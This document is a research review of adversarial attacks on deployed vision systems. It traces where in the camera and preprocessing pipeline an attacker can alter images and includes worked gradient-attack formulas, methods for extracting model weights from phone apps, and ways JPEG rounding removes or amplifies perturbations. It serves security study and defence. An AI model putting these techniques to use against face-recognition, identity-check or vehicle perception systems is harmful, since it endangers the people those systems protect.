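# Attacks on deployed perception systems: where an attacker can alter the input before the model sees it

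## From scene to model input: the stages an image passes through

Computer vision models identify the objects in a picture, detect pedestrians in front of a car, compare a face with a passport photograph, or locate where on a screen a software agent should click. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that in 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to compute small changes to an input that alter a model's output. These altered inputs became known as adversarial examples, and much of the research that followed fed them directly to the model.

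A lens, a sensor, a processing chip, a file format and resizing code usually stand between the scene and a deployed model, and most of them change the values the model receives. What an attacker can achieve therefore depends on the stage at which they can alter the input and on how later stages change that alteration.

### One photograph, stage by stage

Suppose someone photographs a stop sign with a phone and uploads the picture to a service that classifies road signs. Objects in the scene emit or reflect light, and sun, shadow and weather change how much of it reaches the camera. The lens focuses this light on the sensor.

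The sensor is a grid of elements that measure light but not its colour, so manufacturers cover it with a mosaic of colour filters. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of security research on vehicle cameras, explains that the most common mosaic is the Bayer pattern, which repeats a block of two green, one red and one blue filter. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) describes two phases in which the sensor collects light (exposure) and then converts the measurements into digital values (readout). Many sensors read out line by line, so the top and bottom of a picture record slightly different moments. The output is a raw image with one number per pixel, or 12 million numbers for a 12-megapixel phone camera.

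The image signal processor (ISP) turns the raw image into a finished colour picture. Its demosaicing step estimates the two colours that each pixel did not measure, so 24 million of the 36 million values in a 12-megapixel picture are estimates. Denoising reduces random variation, white balance and colour conversion correct the tint, and tone mapping adjusts brightness along a curve. One such curve, gamma compression, replaces a brightness p with Apᵞ, where A and γ are constants. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) points out that engineers designed these steps to please human eyes. The ISP also has to reduce the number of bits per value. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses raw images with 12 and 24 bits per value, whereas an ordinary picture file holds 8.

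Compression turns the finished photograph into a smaller file, usually a JPEG, by discarding detail that people hardly notice. Transmission carries the file to the service, which may compress it again on arrival. Decoding turns the file back into a grid of pixels. The service then resizes the grid, for example from 4,000 by 3,000 pixels to 341 by 256, and crops out the central square of 224 by 224. Normalisation shifts and rescales the pixel values to the range the model was trained on. The resulting model input contains 150,528 numbers, about one for every 239 in the finished photograph.

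The model converts these numbers into a score for each kind of sign, and the surrounding software picks a label and acts on it. In a car, the outputs go to planning and control, which *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) places downstream of the vision system. Software may also use one frame to set the exposure of the next, so Kühr and colleagues draw a control path from the application back to the ISP and the sensor.

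The stages and their order vary between systems. A vehicle camera often sends partly processed sensor data down a cable to an ISP elsewhere in the car, so transmission comes before most of the colour processing. A screenshot involves no lens or sensor. The software that draws the screen produces the image, which is then resized and normalised as usual.

### Why many images give the same model input

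Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, write x for the original image, t for the preprocessing and f for the model. The model receives t(x), and the system outputs f(t(x)). An attacker who targets the model alone looks for an error in f, while one who targets the system needs an error in f(t(x)) and cannot control t.

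Most preprocessing is many-to-one, meaning that different images can produce the same model input. For example, cropping an image from 256 by 256 pixels to 224 by 224 discards 15,360 of its 65,536 pixels, or 23%. Those pixels hold 46,080 colour values with 256 possible levels each, so 256 to the power of 46,080 different originals produce the same cropped image. Rounding to 8 bits removes finer differences, since all brightnesses that round to the same level become equal. Resizing an image to fewer pixels is, in its common forms, a linear operation with far more unknowns than equations.

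In the camera pipeline of *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026), tone mapping and colour correction are invertible, so they lose no information, but JPEG compression is lossy even at a quality setting of 90. Normalisation is also invertible. Rounding after an invertible curve can still merge neighbouring values, so whether information is lost depends on the sequence of steps.

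A change to the image that leaves t(x) the same cannot change the output, however well the attacker understands f. But because different images can produce the same t(x), an attacker who knows t can find a model input that causes an error, then pick the most innocent-looking image that produces it.

### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopted this broad definition because much of the literature had narrowed the term to small alterations of images that the model handled correctly. Vassilev and colleagues still define it as a modified sample. The broad definition suits deployed systems better because an attacker can hold a mask up to a camera without modifying any image.

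When there is an original image to compare with, the perturbation is the difference between it and the attacker's version, and a norm measures its size. For example, suppose four neighbouring grey pixels all have the value 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, and an attacker changes them to 124, 116, 124 and 116. The maximum norm, which is the largest change to any pixel, is 4 levels. Papers usually write this as 4/255, or about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is 8 levels. If preprocessing then shrinks the image by averaging each block of four pixels, the average is still 120, so the perturbation disappears. If the attacker had instead added 4 to all four pixels, both norms would be the same, but the average would be 124, preserving the full change of 4 levels.

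A perturbation's size in the original image is a poor guide to its size when it reaches the model. Sitawarin and colleagues measure it in the original image, which a person might inspect, while *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) limits its size in the image after compression. Perturbation sizes from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

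In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can therefore compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in each input value would shift the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and may only be able to submit images and observe the answers. A grey-box attacker falls in between and might know the architecture but not the weights. An attacker without the target's weights can also try a transfer attack, which means computing the attack on a different model, the surrogate, and hoping it works on the target. These labels usually describe knowledge of the model, f. A white-box attacker may still not know the preprocessing, t, which is easy to forget when a service runs a public model behind private resizing code.

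Attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet the attacker's stated goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error, while a targeted attack must cause a particular one, such as making the model read a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. The rate also depends on which inputs are counted. *MissClick* (2026), a study of attacks on models that read a screenshot and return the coordinates of a click, counts only inputs that the model handled correctly without an attack. One of its models, OS-Atlas, was right on 84.20% of clean inputs, and the untargeted success rate against it was 75.07%. Out of 1,000 screenshots, about 842 would be counted and the attack would succeed on about 632 of them, so dividing by all 1,000 would give a rate of 63%. JPEG compression or a mild blur that the attack had not accounted for reduced the rate from 75.07% to below 21%.

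### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what they know, where they can intervene, what they may change there and what feedback they get. Gilmer and colleagues also ask where the starting image comes from and who moves first, which papers often leave unstated. A defender who moves second can collect the attacker's examples and train on them, but one who moves first has to withstand adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind.

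A single norm cannot adequately describe the changes an attacker is permitted to make. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish alterations that nobody could notice, alterations that preserve the content, inputs that only have to look unsuspicious, inputs that must carry some particular content, and inputs under no constraint at all. One of their examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automated copyright filter. The viewers want the stream to get through and will tolerate odd cropping or a thick border, so a limit of 4/255 per pixel would not describe this attacker's constraints. A sticker on a road sign may also be plainly visible, but it has to work from wherever the car is.

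An attacker's access to a system doesn't determine what they know about it, and *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists access and knowledge separately. Someone who can only place objects in front of a camera may know the model perfectly because the operator uses a public one. A paying customer of an online service can send it any file while knowing nothing about how it works inside. Feedback also varies, with some services returning a confidence score for each class and others only the final decision.

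### The same goal at three entry points

*FAdeML* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018), an early study of how noise filters affect attacks, showed why a threat model should specify where the attacker alters the input. For example, an attacker may want a stop sign to be read as a 60 km/h limit by a system that captures the scene, smooths the image with a filter t and passes it to the model f.

If the attacker can alter the filtered data just before the model, they need a perturbation δ for which f(t(x) + δ) has the wrong sign. The filter doesn't affect δ because it has already been applied. If they can alter the captured data before filtering, they need f(t(x + δ)) to have the wrong sign, so δ must still be effective after smoothing. If they can alter only the scene, they can't edit the digital image directly. They need f(t(c(s′))) to have the wrong sign, where s′ is the altered scene and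 c is capture, which includes the effects of distance, lighting, the lens, the sensor and the ISP's processing.

Khalid and colleagues ran three standard white-box attacks against a network trained on German traffic signs. The attacks had five targeted goals, such as making the network classify a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit or a left turn as a right turn. All five succeeded when the attacker altered the image after it had passed through a smoothing filter, which replaced each pixel with an average over its surroundings. When the same altered images had to pass through the filter, the smoothing prevented the misclassifications but lowered the model's confidence. More smoothing helped only up to a point, around 32 neighbouring pixels in one type of filter, after which it began to erase features the model used. When the researchers included the filter in the attacker's calculation, the misclassifications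 returned with slightly lower confidence.

The experiment showed a difference between attacks before and after a filter, but it did not separate altering the scene from altering the capture. It tested both together by feeding digital images to the filter, without using a camera. It also used only one network and one collection of signs. In a follow-up, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Khalid, Hanif and Shafique kept only the distinction between acting before and after the filter, and judged access to the filter's output very difficult in practice.

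### Who can reach which stage

Researchers still place the attacker at very different points between the scene and the model. *AdvScene* (2026) studies an attacker who attaches a printed patch to an object and then cannot control how cameras view it. In *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), a remote attacker submits images and receives confidence scores. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) assumes an intruder on a computer near the camera who edits the video before the detector receives it. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* places its attacker after compression, directly in front of the model, and describes this as reflecting practical deployment, but that position is plausible only for someone already inside the system. *JECA^2* (2026), which studies models that judge whether images are forgeries, gives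 as examples of such access tampered preprocessing software, which outside vendors often maintain, and insiders who can reach the servers.

An attack can enter at one stage and take effect at another. In the table of vehicle attacks that Kühr and colleagues compiled, 32 enter through the physical world, five through application software and one through the connection between camera and processor. The 32 include nearly all the attacks that exploit the lens or sensor. Kühr and colleagues also found that attacks on later layers tend to do more damage but are often harder to carry out, because the attacker must first break into something else. Their findings apply to cars, whereas a website that accepts photographs from the public lets any visitor enter at a late stage without breaking into anything.

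| Entry point | Who could plausibly reach it | Processing still ahead of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Anyone who can place an object, print, screen or light in view | Everything, from the lens to normalisation |
| Lens or sensor | Someone close enough to aim light, sound or radio signals at the camera | The rest of capture, the ISP, and all later steps |
| Camera connection | Someone with access to the wiring or the device | Usually the ISP, then any compression, cropping and resizing |
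| Image file | Any user of an upload service; someone who substitutes a file for a live camera | Any recompression, then decoding, cropping, resizing and normalisation |
| Video stream | An intruder on the network or on a computer near the camera | Decoding if the stream is still compressed, then resizing and normalisation |
| Screen content | The author of a web page or document that a model reads as a screenshot | Drawing the screen, taking the screenshot, resizing and normalisation |
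| Model input | An insider, or a supplier of tampered preprocessing software | None |

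## The assumption of gradients and direct control of the pixels

Most of the literature on adversarial examples assumes that the attacker has a copy of the model, uses its gradients to work out which pixel values to change, and writes the changed values directly into the model's input. Critics object that few real attackers can do this. Researchers who favour testing against such attackers reply that a sound defence should withstand them anyway.

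### The attack step by step

Training a neural network requires a loss function, which measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer. An algorithm called backpropagation computes how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and the training program adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the same algorithm to compute how much the loss would change if each input value changed slightly. These values form the gradient, which the attacker uses to adjust the input to raise the loss.

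The simplest version takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named it the fast gradient sign method. Write z for the model input, y for the correct label and ε for the largest permitted change to any value. The altered input is

z′ = z + ε · sign(∇L(f(z), y))

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to z, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Each value moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

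For example, suppose a classifier takes four grey pixels a, b, c and d, computes the score 2a − b + c − 3d, and reports a stop sign if the score is positive. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the pixels 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 score 0.2, so the classifier reports a stop sign. Lowering the score raises the loss, so the attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights. With ε at 0.05, the pixels become 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.35. The score falls by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 1 + 3) = 0.35 to −0.15, and the classifier no longer reports a stop sign. An attacker who didn't know the weights and brightened all four pixels by 0.05 would lower the score only to 0.15, and the classifier would still report a stop sign.

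This advantage grows with the size of the image. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that if a linear model has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, the attacker can shift the score by εmn. With 150,528 input values, weights of size 0.001 and an ε of 4/255, that shift is about 2.4, whereas random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.006. In one of their experiments, a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, and the one-step attack raised it to 99%. The attack used an ε of 0.25, which is a visible change but leaves the digits readable to people.

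For a linear model, one step finds the worst permitted change, because the gradient's signs are the same everywhere. Deep networks bend more than this. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is linear around an image and found that it failed, with more bends in the direction of the one-step attack than in random directions. Stronger attacks therefore take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one:

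zₖ₊₁ = Π(zₖ + α · sign(∇L(f(zₖ), y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π is a projection that moves any pixel value more than ε from its original, or outside the valid brightness range, to the nearest permitted value. In the four-pixel example with α = 0.02, the first step lowers the score to 0.06 and the second to −0.08. A third step would move each pixel 0.06 from its original value, so the projection reduces the change to 0.05, and the score ends at −0.15.

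This iterated attack is called projected gradient descent. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) ran iterative attacks for 100 to 10,000 steps. In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the label they want the model to give and steps in the direction that lowers it.

### Knowledge of the gradients and power over the input

The procedure makes two assumptions that papers often merge. The attacker must know the model to compute the gradient, and must be able to write the chosen values into the model's input to use the result. An attacker can easily meet one of these conditions without the other.

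The driver-assistance system OpenPilot has public source code, so an attacker can compute its model's gradients at home, but on the road they can change only what the camera sees. An intruder who overwrites frames just before they reach a company's private detector controls the pixels but can't compute the gradients. A researcher who runs a benchmark on their own computer has both the gradients and control of the pixels.

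Even an attacker with the weights has the gradient only at the model input. If they enter earlier, for example by uploading an image x, they need the gradient with respect to x. By the chain rule this is

∇ₓL = Jₜ(x)ᵀ ∇L

where Jₜ(x) is a table of how much each value of the model input changes when each pixel of x changes. Computing it requires the preprocessing, t. The entries are zero for any pixels that t crops away. For an attacker who alters the scene, the chain also includes light, lens and sensor, which nobody can differentiate exactly. An attacker who is missing part of the chain can try to estimate it, for instance from a surrogate model or the system's answers.

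### Taking weights from apps and devices

Developers publish the weights of many models. Some try to keep their weights private but still give every customer a copy, because a phone has to store a model to run it offline.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) measured how well app developers protect these copies. The researchers collected 46,753 Android apps from US and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. In 602 of those (41%), the developers had not encrypted the model files. For encrypted models, the researchers ran the app on a phone and searched its memory, since an app has to decrypt a model before using it. This yielded models from 66% of the apps with protected models. Vendors license the same model to many apps, so 18 extracted models affected 347 apps. Many of the extracted models were commercial products for recognising faces,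 reading identity cards, or checking that a live person is in front of the camera. The researchers deliberately used simple methods and regard their figures as a lower bound.

An attacker can run a model extracted from a phone but usually cannot compute its gradients directly, because phone formats tend to support only the forward calculation. Compiling a model into such a format still gives it little protection. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes a tool called REOM that converts compiled phone models into a format that supports gradient calculations. It worked on 92.6% of 244 models from real apps. Projected gradient descent then fooled the models in 89.03% of attempts, compared with 10.23% for ordinary black-box attacks.

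Operating systems contain exposed models too. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) found unencrypted weights in 368 of 1,137 model files (32%) from Apple's systems, though not all of the models process images. They also converted 155 of 855 compiled models into a form that standard desktop tools can run. All 22 iPad models they compared in one format were byte-for-byte identical to the iPhone versions, so a model taken from one device can be an exact copy of the model on someone else's.

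Agyemang and colleagues distinguish attackers with full control of a device from remote attackers, who can only send it content such as a message or a photo. A remote attacker might extract every weight from the model on their own phone and use them to compute gradients. They still wouldn't directly control the pixels that reach the recipient's model, because the recipient's phone decodes and resizes whatever they send.

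### Objections from practice

Gilmer and colleagues identified more than fifty defence papers that used the same rules, under which the attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data, may change it by up to ε in some norm, and wins if the model makes a mistake. They called these "toy games" with no link to a specific security concern.

They tested this view by looking for a real scenario to match each of their five kinds of permitted change. A pirate who streams a boxing match has to preserve the content, while a banned visitor who wants to get past both face-recognition cameras and guards needs a disguise that doesn't look suspicious. A spammer needs an image that carries an advertisement, and a thief who tries to unlock a stolen phone with a false face has no constraint on the input. But they found no compelling case that required a change nobody could notice. A subtle change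 may help an attacker avoid detection, but if it fails, the attacker can try a cruder one. For example, an attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which requires no machine learning and works from any angle.

The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet it usually counts as a large change in every common norm. Gilmer and colleagues showed this mismatch using the best defence then available for a standard set of handwritten digits. The defence withstood changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, but it failed every time when they altered only the background and left the digits readable. Drawing a randomly placed line across a digit, which requires no knowledge of the model, typically caused an error within about six tries.

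An attacker can even submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary images. Goodfellow, also a co-author of this paper, disagreed with his colleagues about how much weight to give such errors. He argued that an attacker cares less about how many errors exist than about how easy they are to find and repeat, and whether different models share them. The one-step attack leads to a vanishingly small share of possible images, but it almost always finds an error there.

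Evtimov, Cui and colleagues reached similar conclusions in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020). Their team, mostly at Microsoft, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They concluded that most relevant attackers cannot make small changes to the model input, and that nothing would limit them to small changes if they could. For example, a customer of a cloud vision service who can edit every pixel can send a different picture instead. Attackers without that access have to build an object or project an image, which takes much more effort.

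Evtimov and colleagues found that weaknesses often lay in the code that combined several models' outputs, so a more accurate model would not have helped. Attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every component, weight and setting. Evtimov and colleagues therefore recommend that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. Their evidence is one team's experience, so it shows that such obstacles exist but not how common they are.

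*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) combined a literature review with three cases from industry. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021, 63% dealt with computer vision and 80% ran their experiments on benchmarks.

The first case was Facebook's anti-spam system, which has four layers of checks, some of which don't need machine learning. Research papers often assume a single classifier whose decision the attacker sees at once, but a spammer on Facebook may not learn whether, when or why the system acted. The second case was a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. Apruzzese reported in slides for a talk that the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples in July 2022. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used gradients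 to make such pages. The third case was a contest to evade phishing detectors, where time and knowledge of the field mattered a great deal.

Apruzzese also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved gradients. This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests, because a web page or picture does not reveal how its maker computed it, and a successful attack may never reach a database. All three cases also concern spam and phishing, where attackers have simple tricks that may not work on a camera. Even so, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about detecting network intrusions, cites a paper by Apruzzese and others for the lack of evidence that real attackers use gradients, and adds that they don't have a deployed model's gradients. That may be true of a company's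 network monitor, but anyone can extract some models from a phone and compute their gradients.

### How often practitioners grant the access that attacks need

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) draws on a survey rather than anecdotes. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who worked with AI in industry answered an anonymous 43-question survey, 201 of them in full. Grosse and colleagues compared the replies with what six attacks require. Two tamper with training data, either to lower accuracy (poisoning) or to plant a hidden trigger (backdoors). A third, evasion, uses adversarial examples. The other three copy a model, test whether particular data was used to train it, or infer other properties of the training data.

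Every attack matched some real systems, but often only a few. Outsiders could reach the training data in 6.6% of cases. They could reach both the training data and the running model's inputs, which a backdoor requires, in 4.7%. The access needed to copy a model was much more common, at 35.3%.

For white-box evasion, outsiders need to know the model and be able to submit inputs. Only 4.1% of respondents, or about 11 people, said outsiders could do both. The figure rose to 34.6% when outsiders needed only to be able to submit inputs. Three quarters (75.5%) said that outsiders could not access their model, and 7.7% said it was public. The attacks in many black-box papers need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range, while 36.5% allowed no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% allowed an unlimited number.

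The 4.1% is a share of respondents' projects across all of AI, so it doesn't measure the risk to a particular camera or app. It also measures the access companies intend to give. A developer who ships an encrypted model would probably say that outsiders can't reach it, yet Sun and colleagues extracted models from most such apps. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real exposure may be larger. Nearly half of respondents (48.1%) also adapted models from third parties, so an attacker may be able to get a model closely related to a private one.

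### When robustness is worth its cost

Hardening a model may not be worthwhile even when an attack on it is realistic. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most applications may have no immediate need for adversarially robust models, because these cost more to train and make more mistakes on unaltered inputs.

They illustrate the trade-off with a model that is 95% accurate and is attacked on 1% of its inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are attacks, and the calculation assumes that all of them succeed. The model also gets 5% of the other 9,900 wrong, which adds 495 errors for a total of 595. A robust model unaffected by the attacks breaks even if it also makes 595 errors, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. Robustness is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point,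 even before counting the cost of training.

This result depends heavily on assuming that all errors cost the same. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the break-even accuracy under the same formula is about 86%. Raff and colleagues recognise that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the reach of the courts.

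The researchers class white-box evasion as impractical for the average company, since someone with that much access usually has an easier route. For example, an intruder in a hospital's computers could alter a patient's record instead of the pixels of a scan. They consider evasion realistic when the attacker has partial or no knowledge of the model, but they cite an experiment in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. These classifications rest partly on the researchers' own judgement.

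Raff and colleagues make exceptions for companies whose data has been stolen and for models that reach users' own devices. One example is Cylance, an antivirus program that home users could install. People could take it apart, find the patterns it treated as harmless and add them to malicious files. Raff and colleagues considered robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies. Face-recognition and identity-checking models in phone apps are exposed in the same way, so the second exception covers many of the systems that Sun and colleagues studied.

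### The case for testing against the worst case

A defence that depends on the attacker not knowing the model can fail for every user once someone leaks or extracts it. Athalye and colleagues therefore argue that any compelling threat model should at least assume the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can submit queries. Full white-box access goes beyond this minimum because it includes the weights. They also reject artificial limits on computing time, because a defence is no more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

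Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all of which were said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the gradient was missing, random or useless. The standard attack therefore failed, even though misclassified inputs still existed close to the original. Attacks adapted to each defence broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

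One of the six defences looked much like an ordinary image pipeline. It cropped and rescaled images, stored them with fewer bits, compressed them as JPEGs, or rebuilt them from pieces of clean images. The strongest versions had kept accuracy above 60% under attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random versions of the processing. For steps with no usable gradient, they ran the real step forwards but computed the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the attack produced its chosen wrong label every time. They note that rebuilding images might hold up better against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works. This protection would depend on keeping the process secret.

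These defences could have passed a test against a less informed attacker. An attacker with the weights can do everything that one without them can do, so a defence that withstands the first also withstands the second, provided both may make the same changes to the image. The handwritten-digit defence was among the strongest of its time within its own norm, but it failed completely when Gilmer and colleagues altered the background.

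The worst-case tests measure whether a defence works once its design is known, while the critics mostly ask whether anyone would attack in that way and whether a defence's benefits justify its drawbacks. There is strong reason to assume that the attacker knows the model's weights, because weights leak and a designer can rarely be sure that they haven't. There is much less reason to assume that every attacker controls the pixels directly, because that requires a position inside the system, which engineers can guard. An attacker who has that control can also replace the whole image. A test that limits changes at the model input to 4/255 is therefore not a true worst case, since it assumes more access than most attackers have but excludes changes that they could easily make with that access.

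Small perturbations remain useful for studying what models learn, and Raff and colleagues consider that reason enough to continue the research. A security test of a deployed system should instead give the attacker the weights and the preprocessing, but let them change only what they could change at their entry point.

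## JPEG and upload compression

An attacker who uploads a picture can avoid the phone or camera's JPEG compression by sending a lossless file such as a PNG, but usually cannot control whether the service compresses it on arrival. If it does, the encoder's rounding may remove some of the perturbation before the image reaches the model.

### How JPEG discards detail

The encoder first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value (luminance) and two colour values (chrominance). Luminance is 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B. People see fine detail in brightness better than in colour, so JPEG stores the colour values at a lower resolution (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, 2017). Four neighbouring pixels commonly share one pair of colour values, so they need 6 numbers instead of 12.

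A perturbation that mostly alters colour can disappear at this stage. Suppose an attacker raises red by 2 and lowers green by 1 in two of the four pixels, and does the opposite in the other two. The luminance of each pixel changes by only about 0.01, and the colour changes average to zero.

The encoder then divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values, subtracts 128 so that the values centre on zero, and applies a discrete cosine transform. The transform describes the block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, which range from a uniform tone through gentle slopes to something close to a checkerboard. Each pattern has a coefficient, which measures how much of it the block contains:

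F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ p(x, y) cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

Here p(x, y) is a value in the block, and u and v, which run from 0 to 7, are the horizontal and vertical frequencies of the pattern. C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 for all other frequencies. The transform itself is lossless, because an inverse transform recovers the block from its coefficients.

The main loss comes next, in quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient by a number from an 8 by 8 quantisation table and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. The decoder multiplies by the same number, so a coefficient F with step q comes back as

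F̂ = q · round(F/q)

Quantisation sets any coefficient less than half a step from zero to zero. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel, 2018) identifies quantisation as the only stage, apart from the colour conversion, that removes information. The encoder stores the resulting whole numbers in the file with lossless codes. The decoder unpacks them, multiplies them by their step sizes, reverses the transform, adds 128, rounds to whole pixel values and converts back to red, green and blue.

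Many encoders scale an example table from the JPEG standard according to a "quality" setting from 1 to 100. At quality 50 they use the table unchanged, with luminance steps between 10 and 121. At quality 90 each step is about a fifth as large. The steps are generally larger for high frequencies, because people are less sensitive to those frequencies.

### One block at different qualities

If every pixel in a block has the grey level 130, every value is 2 after the encoder subtracts 128. The coefficient of the uniform pattern is then 16, and the other 63 coefficients are zero. At quality 50 the step for the uniform pattern is also 16, so the encoder stores the coefficient as 1, and the decoder returns 130 for every pixel.

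A coefficient is a weighted sum of the block's 64 pixels, and the squares of its weights add up to 1, so the absolute weights add up to at most √64 = 8. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most 2 grey levels, no coefficient can change by more than 2 × 8 = 16. At quality 50, the step for the highest-frequency luminance coefficient is 99, so JPEG rounds it to zero if its magnitude is below 49.5. That coefficient starts at zero in this block, so JPEG will still round it to zero after any change the attacker is allowed to make.

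If an attacker can change each pixel of a flat grey block by at most 2, a checkerboard that raises and lowers alternate pixels by 2 changes the highest-frequency coefficient the most. That coefficient changes by 13.1, and some others change by less than 5. All these changes round to zero, so the decoder returns the original flat grey.

If the attacker instead brightens the left half of the block by 2 and darkens the right half by 2, the perturbation has the same maximum and Euclidean norms as the checkerboard. But it mainly changes the lowest horizontal frequency, by 14.5, and the step for that coefficient is only 11. Dividing gives 1.3, which rounds to 1 and decodes to 11. Each row of pixels comes back as 132, 132, 131, 130, 130, 129, 128, 128, so the sharp edge becomes a slope but most of the perturbation survives.

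| Quality | Step for the highest frequency | The checkerboard's 13.1 becomes | Step for the lowest horizontal frequency | The left–right pattern's 14.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 14 |
| 75 | 50 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| 50 | 99 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 255 | 0 | 55 | 0 |

At quality 90 even the checkerboard survives, because 13.1 is more than half of 20 and so rounds up to 20. The rounding also distorts the pattern. The decoded change is almost 5 grey levels in the middle of the block, more than the attacker added, and close to zero at the corners.

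Perturbations computed from gradients seldom form such regular patterns. If all 64 pixels change by 2 with irregular signs, the squared changes sum to 256. The transform preserves this total, so the 64 coefficients change by about 2 each. At quality 90, a change of 2 is far too small to survive in the grey block's highest frequency but large enough to survive in its lowest horizontal frequency.

In a real photograph, many coefficients are not near zero to begin with. A coefficient of 5 with a step of 11 rounds to zero, but if the attacker raises it to 7, it rounds to one step and decodes to 11, so a change of 2 becomes a change of 11. Compression therefore removes most small changes and enlarges a few, and an attacker who knows the step sizes can look for coefficients close to a rounding boundary.

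### JPEG as an early defence

Researchers saw the potential of this filtering soon after the first gradient attacks. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, applied the one-step gradient attack to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and then compressed them at quality 75. On unaltered images, the OverFeat network gave its top label an average probability of about 0.6. A perturbation of 1/255 lowered the average probability of that same label to below 0.15, and compression raised it again to just over 0.4. OverFeat classified one picture of an agama lizard as "agama" with 99% probability before the attack, as "rock crab" with 93% after it, and as "agama" with 96% after compression.

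Dziugaite and colleagues found that JPEG compression hardly helped against perturbations of 5/255 and 10/255, although even the largest were barely visible to an untrained eye. They concluded that JPEG was far from a solution.

They also tested whether any disturbance of similar size would have worked. They took the change JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled it randomly across the pixels, and added it to the attacked image in place of the real compression. The model then gave the original label an even lower probability than it had under the attack alone. JPEG's benefit therefore depended on which components it removed, not on disturbance alone.

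Das and colleagues proposed JPEG as a deliberate defence the following year. They tested it on small photographs of objects and on German traffic signs, using the one-step attack and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. In one example, an attack made a network classify a stop sign as a 100 km/h limit, and compression restored the correct label. The attacks' success rate, the share of correctly classified images whose label changed, fell as compression increased but then rose again, probably because compression was damaging the images themselves.

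DeepFool's success on the object photographs fell most steeply at quality 100, even though JPEG's rounding changes very little at that setting. Das and colleagues suggest that DeepFool mostly alters colour, which JPEG stores at a lower resolution at every quality setting.

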